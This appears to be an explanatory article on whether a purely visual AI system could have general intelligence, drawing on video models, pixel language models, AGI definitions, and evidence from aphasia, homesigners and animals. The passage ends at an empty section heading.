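# Can a purely visual AI system have general intelligence? Limits, communication and tests for an agent with one modality

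## Stating the claim: what counts as purely visual and what counts as general

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do, or learn to do, a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A purely visual, or vision-only, system takes in only images or video, with no separate text, sound or touch. Whether one system could be both is an open question in computer vision, the branch of AI that works on images. The answer matters for understanding how far intelligence depends on language and, more practically, for judging the claim that video models can lead to AGI.

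People ask the question now because of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. It learned by predicting the next piece of text over a large part of the web. Without pictures, sound or a body, it could still pick up many new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. If a single modality (one kind of signal, such as text, images or sound) was enough for that, perhaps a different one could be too. Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Visual General Intelligence*, start from GPT-3's result and ask what abilities might emerge if researchers applied a similar recipe to images, video and geometry. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, had already asked the narrower question of whether video models develop a general understanding of vision, as language models did of language.

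### Pixels, networks and denoising

A digital image is a grid of pixels, which are tiny squares of a single colour. A computer usually stores each colour as three numbers, for red, green and blue, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels is stored as 196,608 numbers. These numbers don't mark where a cup ends and the table begins.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations that turns such numbers into other numbers. Adjustable values called parameters determine what it computes. A small network has millions of them, and a large one has many billions. To train the network, developers run it on an example, measure how far the output is from a target, shift every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat. Through training, the network learns to encode its input as an internal pattern of numbers, called a representation. If the representation is useful,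 two photographs of the same cup from different sides produce similar patterns.

The source of the targets matters a good deal here. In supervised learning people provide them, for instance by labelling photographs. In self-supervised learning the targets are already in the data. Developers hide part of a picture, or the next frame of a video, and train the network to fill it in. GPT-3's next-word prediction was also self-supervised, so a visual counterpart trained without captions looks possible.

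Most of the systems in today's debate are video diffusion models. Google describes the method behind its Veo video generator, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A compression network turns each training clip into a smaller block of numbers, which is cheaper to work with than raw pixels.
2. Developers add random noise to the block and train a denoising network to remove it.
3. To make a new video, the system starts from pure noise and applies the denoising network again and again. Each pass is one denoising step and leaves a somewhat clearer video.
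4. The compression network, run in reverse, turns the finished block back into frames.

The random starting noise is the seed, and a different seed gives a different video. In a text-prompted model, the denoising network also receives the prompt, which steers the result. MIT's *Hybrid AI model crafts smooth, high-quality videos in seconds* (2025) explains that models of this type generate the entire clip at once rather than frame by frame. Newer hybrids do generate frames in order.

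### Four places where language can enter

"Purely visual" can restrict four things: a system's input during use, its training data, the form of any intermediate reasoning, and its output. A system can be purely visual in one of these ways and not in the others. A chatbot that answers a question from a screenshot has purely visual input, but it still draws on its training text, so the training data is the first thing to check when asking whether vision is enough. Here, "vision-only" means that a system receives only images or video, both in training and in use. The term doesn't restrict output, since such a system might act by pressing buttons.

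Four kinds of system show how differently the restrictions can fall.

| System | Input during use | Training data | Intermediate reasoning | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | One photograph | Photographs with category labels from people | Internal numbers, no words | One category from a fixed list |
| Veo 3 (video model) | Text prompt, often with a first frame | Video, images and audio, with text captions | Denoising, sometimes after a language model has rewritten the prompt | Video with sound |
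| NitroGen (game agent) | One frame of a game | Gameplay video with the players' button presses | Internal numbers, no words | Gamepad actions |
| VARC (puzzle network) | A coloured grid and a learned task code | Picture puzzles only | Internal numbers, no words | A coloured grid |

Even an image classifier is not quite purely visual. It never receives a sentence, but its training labels divide the world into categories that people chose. ImageNet, the best-known training collection, takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English words. A network trained on it learns to sort photographs the way English speakers would, so its success doesn't show whether it would have found those categories without the labels.

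Video models use language at nearly every stage. Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* lists text and images as inputs, and Google used several of its Gemini language models to caption the training clips at different levels of detail. Another language model may also rewrite the user's prompt before it reaches the video generator. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a tool that adds description, camera motions and sound effects. Wiedemer and colleagues, who tested Veo 3 on dozens of visual tasks, say the rewriter probably solved some of them, such as Sudoku. They also found that a language model alone could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot navigation task from the image, so the rewriter does not explain all of Veo 3's results. Even so, Veo 3 is far from vision-only, and its successors seem to be moving further away.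 Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the model card of a newer video generator, lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, and says the training data included text in its own right as well as in captions.

Game agents come closer. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that receives a single frame and returns joystick positions and button presses. The researchers started from the design of a robot-control model and removed the part that handles language. For training, they collected 40,000 hours of public gameplay video from more than 1,000 games, in which the players had chosen to display their controller on screen. Software read the button presses off that display, and the researchers then masked the display so that the agent could not copy them.

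Two traces of language remain. The agent encodes each frame with SigLIP 2, an image network from a family that learns by matching pictures with text, so captions have very likely shaped how it represents a scene. Many of the training frames also show writing, such as livestream chats and prompts to subscribe. This rendered text reaches the system as a picture of letters, so it does not break the vision-only restriction. People likewise take in text only through sight or touch.

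Leaving language out limited how Magne and colleagues tested the agent. They picked tasks in which the opening image makes it clear enough what to do, and left tasks that need a spoken or written goal for later work. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) built a similar agent on the principle that it should get the same pixels as a human player, and they also name text control as future work. Both teams therefore seem to want language back, though as a way to give the agent instructions.

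VARC is the strictest of the four. Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025), in *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, trained it from scratch on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, before and after, and the network has to produce the "after" grid for a new case. Hu and colleagues place every grid on a larger canvas at varying sizes and positions, so that a standard vision network can process it like a photograph. The network is given a task code instead of an instruction stating the rule. This code is a set of numbers that starts out random for each new puzzle and is adjusted during a short round of extra training on that puzzle's two to four examples. Several such networks combined solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the original ARC test, with two attempts allowed at each, which is about the average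 researchers have reported for people.

VARC uses no captions, prompts or words at any point and gets a respectable score on a test of abstract reasoning, but it does nothing except ARC puzzles. The broadest system in the table also uses the most language, and VARC, the most purely visual, is the narrowest. Four examples cannot show that breadth requires language, and there is some evidence that it does not. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025), a team working with Meta trained two kinds of image network on the same pictures, one with captions and one by self-supervision alone. The caption-free networks gained more from added data and size, and at up to seven billion parameters they matched the captioned kind on a wide range of tests. Some of those tests involved answering questions about images, so the evaluation still used language. The comparison therefore suggests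 only that captions may not be necessary for training a network to represent pictures well.

The column for intermediate reasoning is the hardest to fill in confidently. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) say that a system's thoughts might take the form of language, images or something more abstract, and that these thoughts may be difficult or impossible to evaluate. "No words" in the table means only that the designers didn't build in a verbal step.

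### Three standards of generality

"General" needs the same treatment, because researchers use at least three standards, and a vision-only system fares differently under each.

One standard for intelligence is how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter (2007) formalized this standard in *Universal Intelligence* and insisted that a definition of intelligence should not depend on any particular set of senses. They also did not assume that a machine understands instructions, so the tester guides it with rewards, as with a laboratory animal. The standard does not exclude a system that receives only images, but such a system does worse wherever success depends on something it cannot see. How much this lowers its overall score depends on which environments are included and how they are weighted.

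A different standard is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which François Chollet, who created ARC, proposed as a definition of intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Someone who has played ten thousand games of chess may be very good at it, but that alone tells us little about how quickly they would learn a new game. The latest test in this line, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), counts the moves a system takes to solve game-like environments it has never seen before. A system beats the test if, on average across these environments, it needs no more moves than people do. A vision-only system could in principle do very well by this standard if the new tasks are presented as pictures, but it might learn slowly because it lacks background knowledge that other systems got from text.

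A vision-only system fares worst under a standard that requires coverage of human abilities. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) require an AI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide human cognition into ten components worth 10% each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. Auditory processing is one of the ten, and working memory also includes an auditory part, so a system without sound must score below 90%, however well it reasons. The standard penalizes other restrictions equally. GPT-4, a 2023 model that dealt mainly in text, scored zero for both vision and hearing. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a review of AGI definitions, explains that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues scored fail because the standard demands parity across the entire profile of abilities and their profiles are uneven.

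Supporters of coverage do not all set the same requirements. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also list ten human faculties, including perception, learning, reasoning and social cognition, and would compare a system with a broad sample of adults on each. But they note that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, even if each additional one probably helps. A system might therefore count as general without hearing, but not without language, because their list includes mastery of at least one language. The list also puts reading comprehension under visual perception, so a system that could not read would fall short on vision too.

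So the same machine could pass as a fast learner, do moderately well across environments and fail outright on coverage. A claim that vision can lead to general intelligence has no definite meaning until its author chooses one of these criteria.

### The white paper's case for a visual path

The fullest statement of the case for vision is the August 2026 white paper by Kataoka and colleagues. It grew out of a full-day workshop on visual general intelligence at that year's Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), one of the field's main meetings. The authors come from universities and from companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and most of the paper consists of signed contributions. They ask what a system can understand, predict and generalise from vision, either before anyone connects it to language or while the two interact, and they say that they are not rejecting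 language.

Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Veo 3 study, favors generative video models as a route to generality. Language models became general through large networks, web-scale data and the task of generating text, and he sees no reason why video should not benefit from scale in the same way. The argument for generation is that it leaves fewer shortcuts. A network that only has to name the animal in a photograph can answer "cow" whenever there is grass, but one that has to produce the scene must get the cow, grass, light and shadows right. Video is the natural format because a still image is a special case of it.

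The argument about shortcuts is good, but the conclusion is narrower than it may sound. Geirhos defines visual intelligence as the ability to solve any visual task without specific training for it. A system could have this generality within vision and still be unable to follow a contract or hold a conversation. The main evidence also comes from Veo 3, which uses captions and text prompts, so it cannot show what vision achieves alone.

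In their own contribution, Hirokatsu Kataoka and several co-authors go further and describe vision as a "potentially independent path" to general intelligence. Animals perceived, predicted and acted long before anyone spoke, so not all intelligent behaviour requires language. They hypothesise that three training objectives would together produce what none produces alone. Predicting the next visual state requires a network to model the objects, motion and physical constraints that determine it. Generation requires it to represent what could exist, including situations that never occurred. Reconstruction, such as recovering a three-dimensional scene from a few photographs, requires it to infer what the photographs don't show.

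Kataoka et al. accept that such a model of the world would not be enough. The system would also have to use its knowledge for new goals. They propose a visual version of what GPT-3 did with examples in a prompt, in which the system sees a few solved cases as pictures and infers the task without retraining. VARC achieves part of this, but it retrains on every puzzle. The three-part hypothesis is untested.

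Yuki Asano, of the University of Technology Nuremberg, doubts that a larger network of the present kind would be enough. Today's systems train once on a prepared dataset and then stay fixed. Asano wants a system that learns continuously from its own stream of visual experience, without labels or tasks chosen in advance. It would first learn which parts of a scene belong together, which objects persist when hidden, and which changes come from its own movement. Asano points out that babies do this before they can talk. The system would get language later, as an interface through which people can name things, set goals and occasionally correct it.

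Asano's claim differs from Kataoka's on the grid of restrictions because Asano's finished system would use language, making it vision-first rather than vision-only. Evidence that a network can learn objects and depth without captions would support Asano's claim, but it wouldn't settle whether a network could do without words altogether. Much of the enthusiasm for a visual path seems to be for the more modest vision-first claim. Other contributors want touch and sound from the start, or hold that a system must act in the world to understand it.

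The researchers do not settle on a common definition, and they say so. Aditi Raghunathan thinks creativity should be a central test, Yilun Du's test is whether a robot can act reliably in unfamiliar places, and Zhuang Liu's is whether a system knows when and where to look. A frozen video model that solved every visual task it was given would satisfy Geirhos but fail Asano's requirement that it keep learning. Kataoka and colleagues think it may be premature to ask whether vision has already become a path to general intelligence. As a nearer milestone, they propose establishing whether intelligence can be observed to emerge from visual experience at all.

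## Checking what images can carry in principle

Before looking for intelligence that emerges from visual experience, it makes sense to check whether anything rules it out, such as a kind of information that images cannot carry. Legg and Hutter's standard, achieving goals across a wide range of environments, suits this check because its formula lets us see what changes when images replace another kind of input.

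### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter describe an agent and an environment that take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent replies with an action. Almost any game, puzzle or job fits this scheme. The agent's universal intelligence is

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

where the sum Σ runs over every environment μ in a set E.

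- π is the agent, a rule that turns everything that has happened so far into the next action.
- μ is one environment. E contains every environment that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop can print it. A random string of the same length has high complexity.
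- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so simple environments count most.
- Υ is the final score.

Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would score very low because it gets a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and almost none in the rest.

Nobody can compute K exactly, so this is more a definition than a test, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward. The weights are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance over many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation) that motivates the weights. Neither problem matters much here, because the argument about images applies to one environment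 at a time.

### The re-encoding argument

An observation in this framework is a symbol from a finite set. It could stand for a sentence, a temperature or a sound. For example, an agent might do well in an environment whose observations are short sounds.

1. Assign each possible sound its own image, so that no two sounds share one.
2. Build a new environment that behaves exactly like the old one but shows the assigned image instead of playing the sound.
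3. Put a decoder in front of the agent. It looks up which sound each image stands for and passes that on.
4. The agent and decoder together now receive only images. They choose the same actions as before and earn the same expected reward.

A strict version would put the reward in the picture too, perhaps as the brightness of one corner.

These steps don't depend on anything specific to sounds or images. A text-only system could receive a photograph as a written list of pixel values, and the same reasoning would hold. The argument therefore removes an objection to vision, but it also shows that no modality, including vision, has a special advantage.

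Re-encoding sounds as images leaves the expected reward V in each environment unchanged, but it may change the environment's weight. A program for the new environment may have to include the rule that assigns images to sounds, which can add a fixed number of bits to K. Legg and Hutter describe a similar constant that arises when they change the computer on which they measure program length, and they expect it to be small. Still, ten extra bits divide a weight by about a thousand, so the agent's overall Υ may differ.

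The argument assumes that the mapping loses nothing, that the agent has enough computing power to decode the images, and that someone or something renders the information as images. The third assumption is the hardest to meet. A lossless mapping only requires enough pixels, and looking up a known code takes little computation. But a camera pointed at a ringing telephone doesn't record the ring. Someone has to install a microphone and a program that draws its signal, and the vision-only system is then one component of a larger system that can hear. Without the renderer, a ringing phone and a silent one may produce the same image, and better reasoning about that image cannot tell them apart.

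Text is the great exception. People have already done the rendering, in books, on screens and on street signs.

### How much fits in one image

Simple arithmetic shows how much room there is.

| Signal | Calculation | Size in bits | Number that fit in one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour image, 1024 by 1024 | 1,048,576 pixels × 3 colours × 8 bits | 25,165,824 | 1 |
| 500-word page in plain coding | 500 words × 6 characters × 8 bits | 24,000 | about 1,050 |
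| One second of sound | 16,000 samples × 16 bits | 256,000 | about 98 |

At 24 frames a second, uncompressed video of this size can carry about 600 million bits a second, more than 2,000 times as much as the sound. Video therefore has enough capacity to carry text and ordinary audio.

These are upper limits. An image that held a thousand pages of text would look like coloured static, and the compression that phones apply to photographs would destroy the text. A page that people can read uses about a tenth of a percent of the image's capacity. The rest goes to margins and to making the letters legible. Capacity is also a poor guide to usefulness, since a photograph of gravel has the same limit as a photograph of a contract of the same size.

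Some writers see the richness of images as a reason to move away from text. The blog post *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* describes a photograph of a boat in more than ninety words and still misses the pattern of the ripples and the shape of the rocks. The example supports the point that captions lose most of a picture's detail, but it doesn't show that the missing detail would help with a legal question. The post also forecasts systems that learn from video and audio together, not from vision alone.

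### How language models read pixels

An ordinary language model never receives the shapes of letters. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A pixel language model has no vocabulary and works from a picture of the text. Rust, Lotz and colleagues (2022), in *Language Modelling with Pixels*, built an early one called PIXEL, which works as follows:

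1. A renderer draws the text on a strip 16 pixels high and 8,464 pixels wide.
2. The system cuts the strip into 529 square patches.
3. During training it hides a quarter of the patches, in runs of up to six, so that whole words or phrases can disappear.
4. The network processes the visible patches and fills in the missing pixels.
5. For a specific task, developers replace the part that draws pixels with a small classifier and train the network further on labelled examples.

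Rust and colleagues trained PIXEL on pictures of about 3.1 billion words, nearly all of them English, and compared it with BERT, a token-based model trained on roughly the same text. After further training on labelled sentences, PIXEL identified the parts of speech of English words with 96.7% accuracy, against 97.2% for BERT. In Coptic, whose alphabet is mostly missing from BERT's vocabulary, PIXEL reached 96.0% and BERT 26.5%.

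Before it is trained on labelled examples, PIXEL meets the definition of a vision-only system. It learned a good deal about language without tokens, captions or sound. Restricting a system to images hardly limits what it can learn if those images include rendered text. In principle, it could study law, history or the rules of chess from the same pages people read.

*Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (Kesen, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to sixteen languages and reports an average score of 76.1 over five sets of language tasks. The token-based model XLM-R averaged 78.2, but it had seen about a hundred languages and far more text in each. In the smaller pixel models, sentences with the same meaning in different languages had increasingly similar representations in the deeper layers. This suggests that the networks move from representing how the letters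 look towards representing what the sentences mean.

Generating text as pixels is harder than reading it. When a network that predicts each pixel separately is unsure of the next word, it tends to average the plausible ones into a grey smudge. *MIXAR* (Hu, Tai and colleagues, 2026) added a second round of training that rewards the model when its output looks like real text and matches the true continuation. This raised its accuracy at generating text by up to 2.3 times on multilingual tests. On tasks that only require choosing an answer, MIXAR performs about as well as comparable token-based models. But it has about half a billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion, so it is still unclear whether reading pixels at scale would produce a range of abilities like GPT-3's.

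### Pictures of text as compressed memory

The larger systems that read pictures of text are instead designed to save computation. The computation needed to process a text grows roughly with the square of its number of tokens, so developers want to fit a page into fewer tokens.

Wei, Sun and Li (2025), in *DeepSeek-OCR*, start with a page image of, say, 1024 by 1024 pixels and divide it into 4,096 patches. One network examines small neighbourhoods of patches, a compressor then reduces the 4,096 to 256 vision tokens, and a further network relates these tokens across the whole page. Finally, a language model with three billion parameters writes out the text. Smaller images give 100 or 64 vision tokens. The compression rate is the number of text tokens the page would have needed, divided by the number of vision tokens. On 100 English pages, accuracy fell as the rate rose:

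| Text tokens on the page | Rate with 100 vision tokens | Accuracy | Rate with 64 vision tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600–700 | 6.7× | 98.5% | 10.5× | 96.5% |
| 900–1,000 | 9.7× | 96.8% | 15.1× | 85.9% |
| 1,200–1,300 | 12.6× | 87.1% | 19.7× | 59.1% |

"Ten times compression" refers to the number of tokens, and the sequence gets shorter because each vision token is much bigger than a text token. A text token picks one entry out of about 129,000, which takes 17 bits, while a vision token is a list of around a thousand numbers. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether pictures store language more efficiently.

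DeepSeek-OCR also uses its language model to guess some of the text. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave it pages of random letters. With 64 vision tokens, accuracy was 88% on ordinary text but about 20% on random letters. With 256 tokens, accuracy on random letters was still only 62%. When they misspelled "already" as "ayreadl", the system corrected it. PaddleOCR, a conventional program that recognises characters in a separate step, still got about 90% of the random text right. Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from linguistic guesswork. That may go too far, because random letters can't be predicted from the letters before them, so they carry more information than ordinary text and are harder to send through any channel. But the system clearly guesses some of the text, and guessing doesn't help with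 unfamiliar names or serial numbers.

*Glyph* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to very long documents. *Jane Eyre* takes about 240,000 text tokens but only about 80,000 vision tokens as compact page images, so the whole novel fits in a model with room for 128,000 tokens. An automated search picks the font, spacing and resolution. At three to four times compression, Glyph roughly matched Qwen3-8B, a text model of similar size, on tests with long documents. On a test of finding and tracking facts in a long text, sharper images raised its score from 72% at an average compression of 4.0 to 95% at 1.2, but by then most of the saving was gone. Glyph did so poorly on long random identifiers that Cheng and colleagues left that task out. *Pixels for Programs?* (2026) similarly cautions that a machine's ability to read text in images does not make a tightly packed picture of source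 code equivalent to the code.

Work in 2026 has mostly focused on improving how well models read text from images or on selecting what to compress. *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2026) raised the score on a document-reading benchmark from 87.4 to 91.1 with at most 1,120 vision tokens a page. *RAGOCR* (2026) varies the compression rate within a text, while *OpticalRAG* (2026) stores whole document collections as page images and retrieves the parts relevant to a question.

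None of these compression systems is vision-only. DeepSeek-OCR combines an image network trained on captions with a language model as its decoder, and 10% of its training data was plain text. Its successor replaced the caption-trained network with a small language model, and Glyph started from a model that already handled text and images. These systems are good evidence that pictures can carry long documents, but PIXEL and its relatives are better evidence that a network can learn language from pictures.

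### When an image channel is a language channel

Images can carry language if they include a system of signs that people use to communicate, such as writing or footage of sign language. An image channel limited to natural scenes lacks such a system, even if it has the same number of pixels. A photograph can show an empty chair, but not the rule that nobody may sit there until Friday. Negation, conditions, dates and laws are easy to write down but very hard to show in a natural scene. Someone could arrange pebbles on a beach to spell out a contract in code, but the pebbles would then be a form of writing.

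Real visual datasets mix scenes with writing. Street scenes include shop signs, and the gameplay videos used to train NitroGen include chat messages. Anyone who claims that a system became intelligent through vision alone should therefore report how much writing its training images contained. Systems trained on a million scanned books and on a million hours of forest footage are both vision-only, but only the forest system could show what vision achieves without language.

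The blog post *Vision Models will replace Language Models (Draft)* argues that every language task can become a task of turning one image into another, and notes that "Humans read text visually". This is the usual reply to the objection that reading text from pixels is cheating because it brings language into a purely visual system. Researchers also use pixel language models to study human readers. *Reading Time Modeling with Pixel-Based Language Models* (2026) blurs the upcoming words to imitate how people see text just beyond the point they are looking at.

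The reply is right that rendered text satisfies the vision-only restriction. But it doesn't show that intelligence is possible without language, because the books were written by people who had language. The comparison with people is also loose, since most people learn to read a language they can already speak or sign, whereas PIXEL has to learn the language from print.

### What a system can learn from an image

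The re-encoding argument assumes that the agent already has the decoder. It allows any one-to-one mapping, including one that encrypts every page before drawing it. An encrypted page carries exactly as much information as the original, and an agent with the key can recover all of it. Without the key, an agent would probably learn almost nothing from the encrypted pages alone.

Ordinary print is far easier to learn from than a cipher, but there is still a measurable gap between what the images carry and what a network learns from them. In *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared PIXEL with BERT again. They first left both trained networks unchanged and added only a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier reached 66.7% accuracy with PIXEL and 86.1% with BERT, where guessing gives about 50%. Retraining the whole networks raised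 these figures to 85.9% and 92.3%. On a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, BERT reached 76% after two passes through the data. In the run that Tang and colleagues show, PIXEL stayed near chance for ten passes and reached 62% after twenty-five.

Both networks had trained on much the same English, so missing information probably doesn't explain the difference. Some of it may come from the training target, since BERT only has to recover missing words, while PIXEL also has to reproduce the strokes of the letters. However, once trained, PIXEL lost much less accuracy than BERT when the text contained typing errors.

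Large models that take both text and images often do worse when a question is shown as an image instead of text, though the size of the gap varies a lot. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 1.6 points lower on questions shown as images, while GPT-5.2 scored 11.7 points lower. *Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that much of this gap did not come from misreading the images. One model, Qwen3-VL-8B, solved 94% of a set of school maths problems as text but 31% as images. When it first copied out the image and then solved its own copy, it got 95%, which shows that it could read the problems. Most of the models wrote far shorter answers to images and skipped the working.

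Sun and colleagues closed the gap in the two models they retrained by pairing images with the step-by-step reasoning each model had produced when given the same problems as text. A vision-only system would have no text-based reasoning to copy, so it would have to learn those steps from images.

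## Using the evidence from people and animals

A system that learned only from pictures would have to reason without any text to imitate. People and animals offer some evidence about what it could do, because many animals and some people think without language, and many people live without one of the senses. Lacking language and lacking a sense need separate treatment because either can occur without the other. Someone with severe aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage, may see and hear normally, and someone born blind usually speaks as fluently as anyone else. A vision-only system that had never seen writing would lack both language and every sense except sight.

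### Thinking without words

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that language doesn't do our thinking, even though many people experience thinking as silent talking. Part of their evidence comes from brain imaging. A network of areas in the left hemisphere becomes active whenever people understand or produce language, whether it is spoken, written or signed. Researchers locate these areas in each volunteer and then measure their activity during other tasks. The areas are largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about what another person believes, which rely on other parts of the brain.

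A brain area that looks quiet in a scanner might still contribute something, so people who have lost language are a better test. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men in their fifties with severe aphasia. When the men had to match a sentence to one of two pictures, they could not reliably tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man". Yet they could subtract in either order, as in 90 − 60 and 60 − 90. They also solved problems with brackets, like 20 − (5 + 3), where working left to right gives the wrong answer. The men still understood many single words and read digits without error, so they were calculating without grammar more than without any language. Fedorenko and colleagues cite other people with severe aphasia who can reason logically, plan, find their way around and work out what someone else believes.

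Average results from larger groups are less favourable. Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues (2015), in *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia*, compared 37 stroke patients with aphasia and 23 without. One task was to arrange pictures so that they told a story. The patients with aphasia scored 35% on average, and the others scored 61%. When they only had to match photographs of faces, the two groups scored 81% and 84%. Baldo and colleagues conclude that language supports complex reasoning, perhaps because people silently talk themselves through a problem.

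The patients with aphasia also had about four times as much damaged brain tissue. Baldo and colleagues corrected statistically for the total amount of damage, but that doesn't account for which neighbouring areas a stroke hit. Only 13.5% of the aphasic patients scored in the clinically impaired range on the story task. Both sets of results can be true, because if even a few people reason well with very little language, language is not necessary for that reasoning, though it may still help most people.

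Watumull raises a more theoretical objection in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replying to Fedorenko and colleagues that language creates thoughts instead of merely expressing them. But the argument rests on linguistic theory and the philosophy of art, and it doesn't explain how the three men could do their sums.

Some animals can make tools without human language. In 2002 Alex Weir, Jackie Chappell and Alex Kacelnik reported that Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow, bent a straight piece of wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a pipe. She did this in nine out of ten trials. Biologists later found that wild-caught crows of the same species also bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have adapted an existing habit rather than invented a new technique.

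An experiment with orangutans by Natacha Mendes, Daniel Hanus and Josep Call (2007) is harder to explain away. They left a peanut floating out of reach in a narrow upright tube with a little water at the bottom. All five orangutans collected water from a drinker in their mouths and spat it into the tube until the peanut rose. The orangutans could see the peanut, but nobody had shown them how to get it.

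### What language adds to number

Some deaf people grow up without a spoken or signed language because they cannot hear speech and nobody around them signs. They invent their own gestures, called homesign, to communicate with family and friends. Homesigners can see, have social lives and often have jobs, so studying them can show what a conventional language adds.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four homesigners in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29, and compared them with four hearing Nicaraguans who had not gone to school and two deaf users of American Sign Language. (The "model" in the title is a person to learn a language from.) All four homesigners could recognise money and compare its value.

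In one set of tasks, participants had to produce as many objects as the experimenter had presented. With one, two or three objects, the homesigners were right 93% of the time. With more than three, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 91% for the hearing group and 94% for the signers. The homesigners' answers were usually close, so they could estimate large numbers reasonably well.

Another task shows that the homesigners' difficulty lies in counting. Participants had to say how many items were on a card. When they saw the card too briefly to count, homesigners were right on 31% of the larger sets and hearing participants on 34%. With unlimited time, the hearing participants did far better because they counted, but the homesigners reached only 44%.

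The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. Spaepen and colleagues put objects in a box, held up fingers to show how many there were, and then added some, removed some or just stirred them. Homesigners repeated the original gesture on 97% of trials when the number had not changed, and never when it had. But they lacked a reliable procedure for finding the number, which most people get from learning to count.

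A list of number words may not be the only way to keep an exact count. A Columbia University research page describes deaf Nicaraguan adults who had no count list they could recite but could still judge large sets exactly in certain situations. A picture with one tally mark for each sheep could also replace the words. So the result is some evidence that a system without language would need another way to keep count, but not that it could never have one.

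### What language adds to understanding beliefs

Language may matter more for understanding other people. A false-belief task tests whether someone can predict how another person will act on a mistaken belief. Scientific American describes a version that needs almost no words. A sequence of pictures shows two boys putting a toy under a bed. One boy leaves the room, and the other moves the toy. The participant then chooses the picture that completes the story. Someone who understands false belief chooses the picture of the returning boy looking under the bed.

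Pyers and Senghas gave this task to two groups of deaf signers in Nicaragua, in *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009). Nicaraguan Sign Language began in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when deaf children came together at a school in Managua and started to create it among themselves. The older group, by then adults, had learned an early version of the language as children. The younger group had learned a richer version, with more signs for mental states such as "know" and "think".

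The older signers used few mental-state signs and generally failed the false-belief task, while the younger ones were more likely to pass. Pyers and Senghas followed the signers for two years, and those whose language developed in that time also got better at the task. The older group had more years of social life, so social experience alone cannot explain the younger group's advantage. Some other change, such as meeting more people, could have improved both the signers' language and their performance.

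In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) asked whether a lifetime of watching people is enough to learn to understand false beliefs. They tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, six of the older Nicaraguan signers and eight hearing Spanish speakers with little or no schooling. The homesigners did as well as the others at working out what another person could see and how an object looked from the other side of a table. They also knew that an instant photograph of a toy duck would still show the duck after someone had replaced the toy with a truck.

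In the test of false belief, each participant first chose a plate with four cookies and discovered that the cookies were fake, or opened a matchbox and found a key. The participant then had to predict what a newcomer would choose.

| Group | Passed the cookie task | Passed the matchbox task |
|---|---|---|
| Homesigners | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Older Nicaraguan signers | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Unschooled Spanish speakers | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

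The homesigners failed the test because they predicted that the newcomer would act on what the homesigners themselves now knew. If watching were enough, they should have passed, since they had spent decades watching people act on their beliefs, which is much the same behaviour that a video model's training clips show.

However, four people is a very small sample. If each had an even chance of passing the cookie task, all four would still fail one time in sixteen. Half the Spanish speakers failed too, so language does not guarantee success, and unfamiliarity with this sort of game may have contributed. Begby (2023), in *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects*, objects that deaf people with little early language regularly manage everyday activities that require them to understand others, and argues that a failed laboratory task should not outweigh that. This is a good reason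 not to say that homesigners cannot understand other minds. But it does not explain why they found this kind of prediction so difficult, and their limited language remains a plausible explanation.

### Living without a sense

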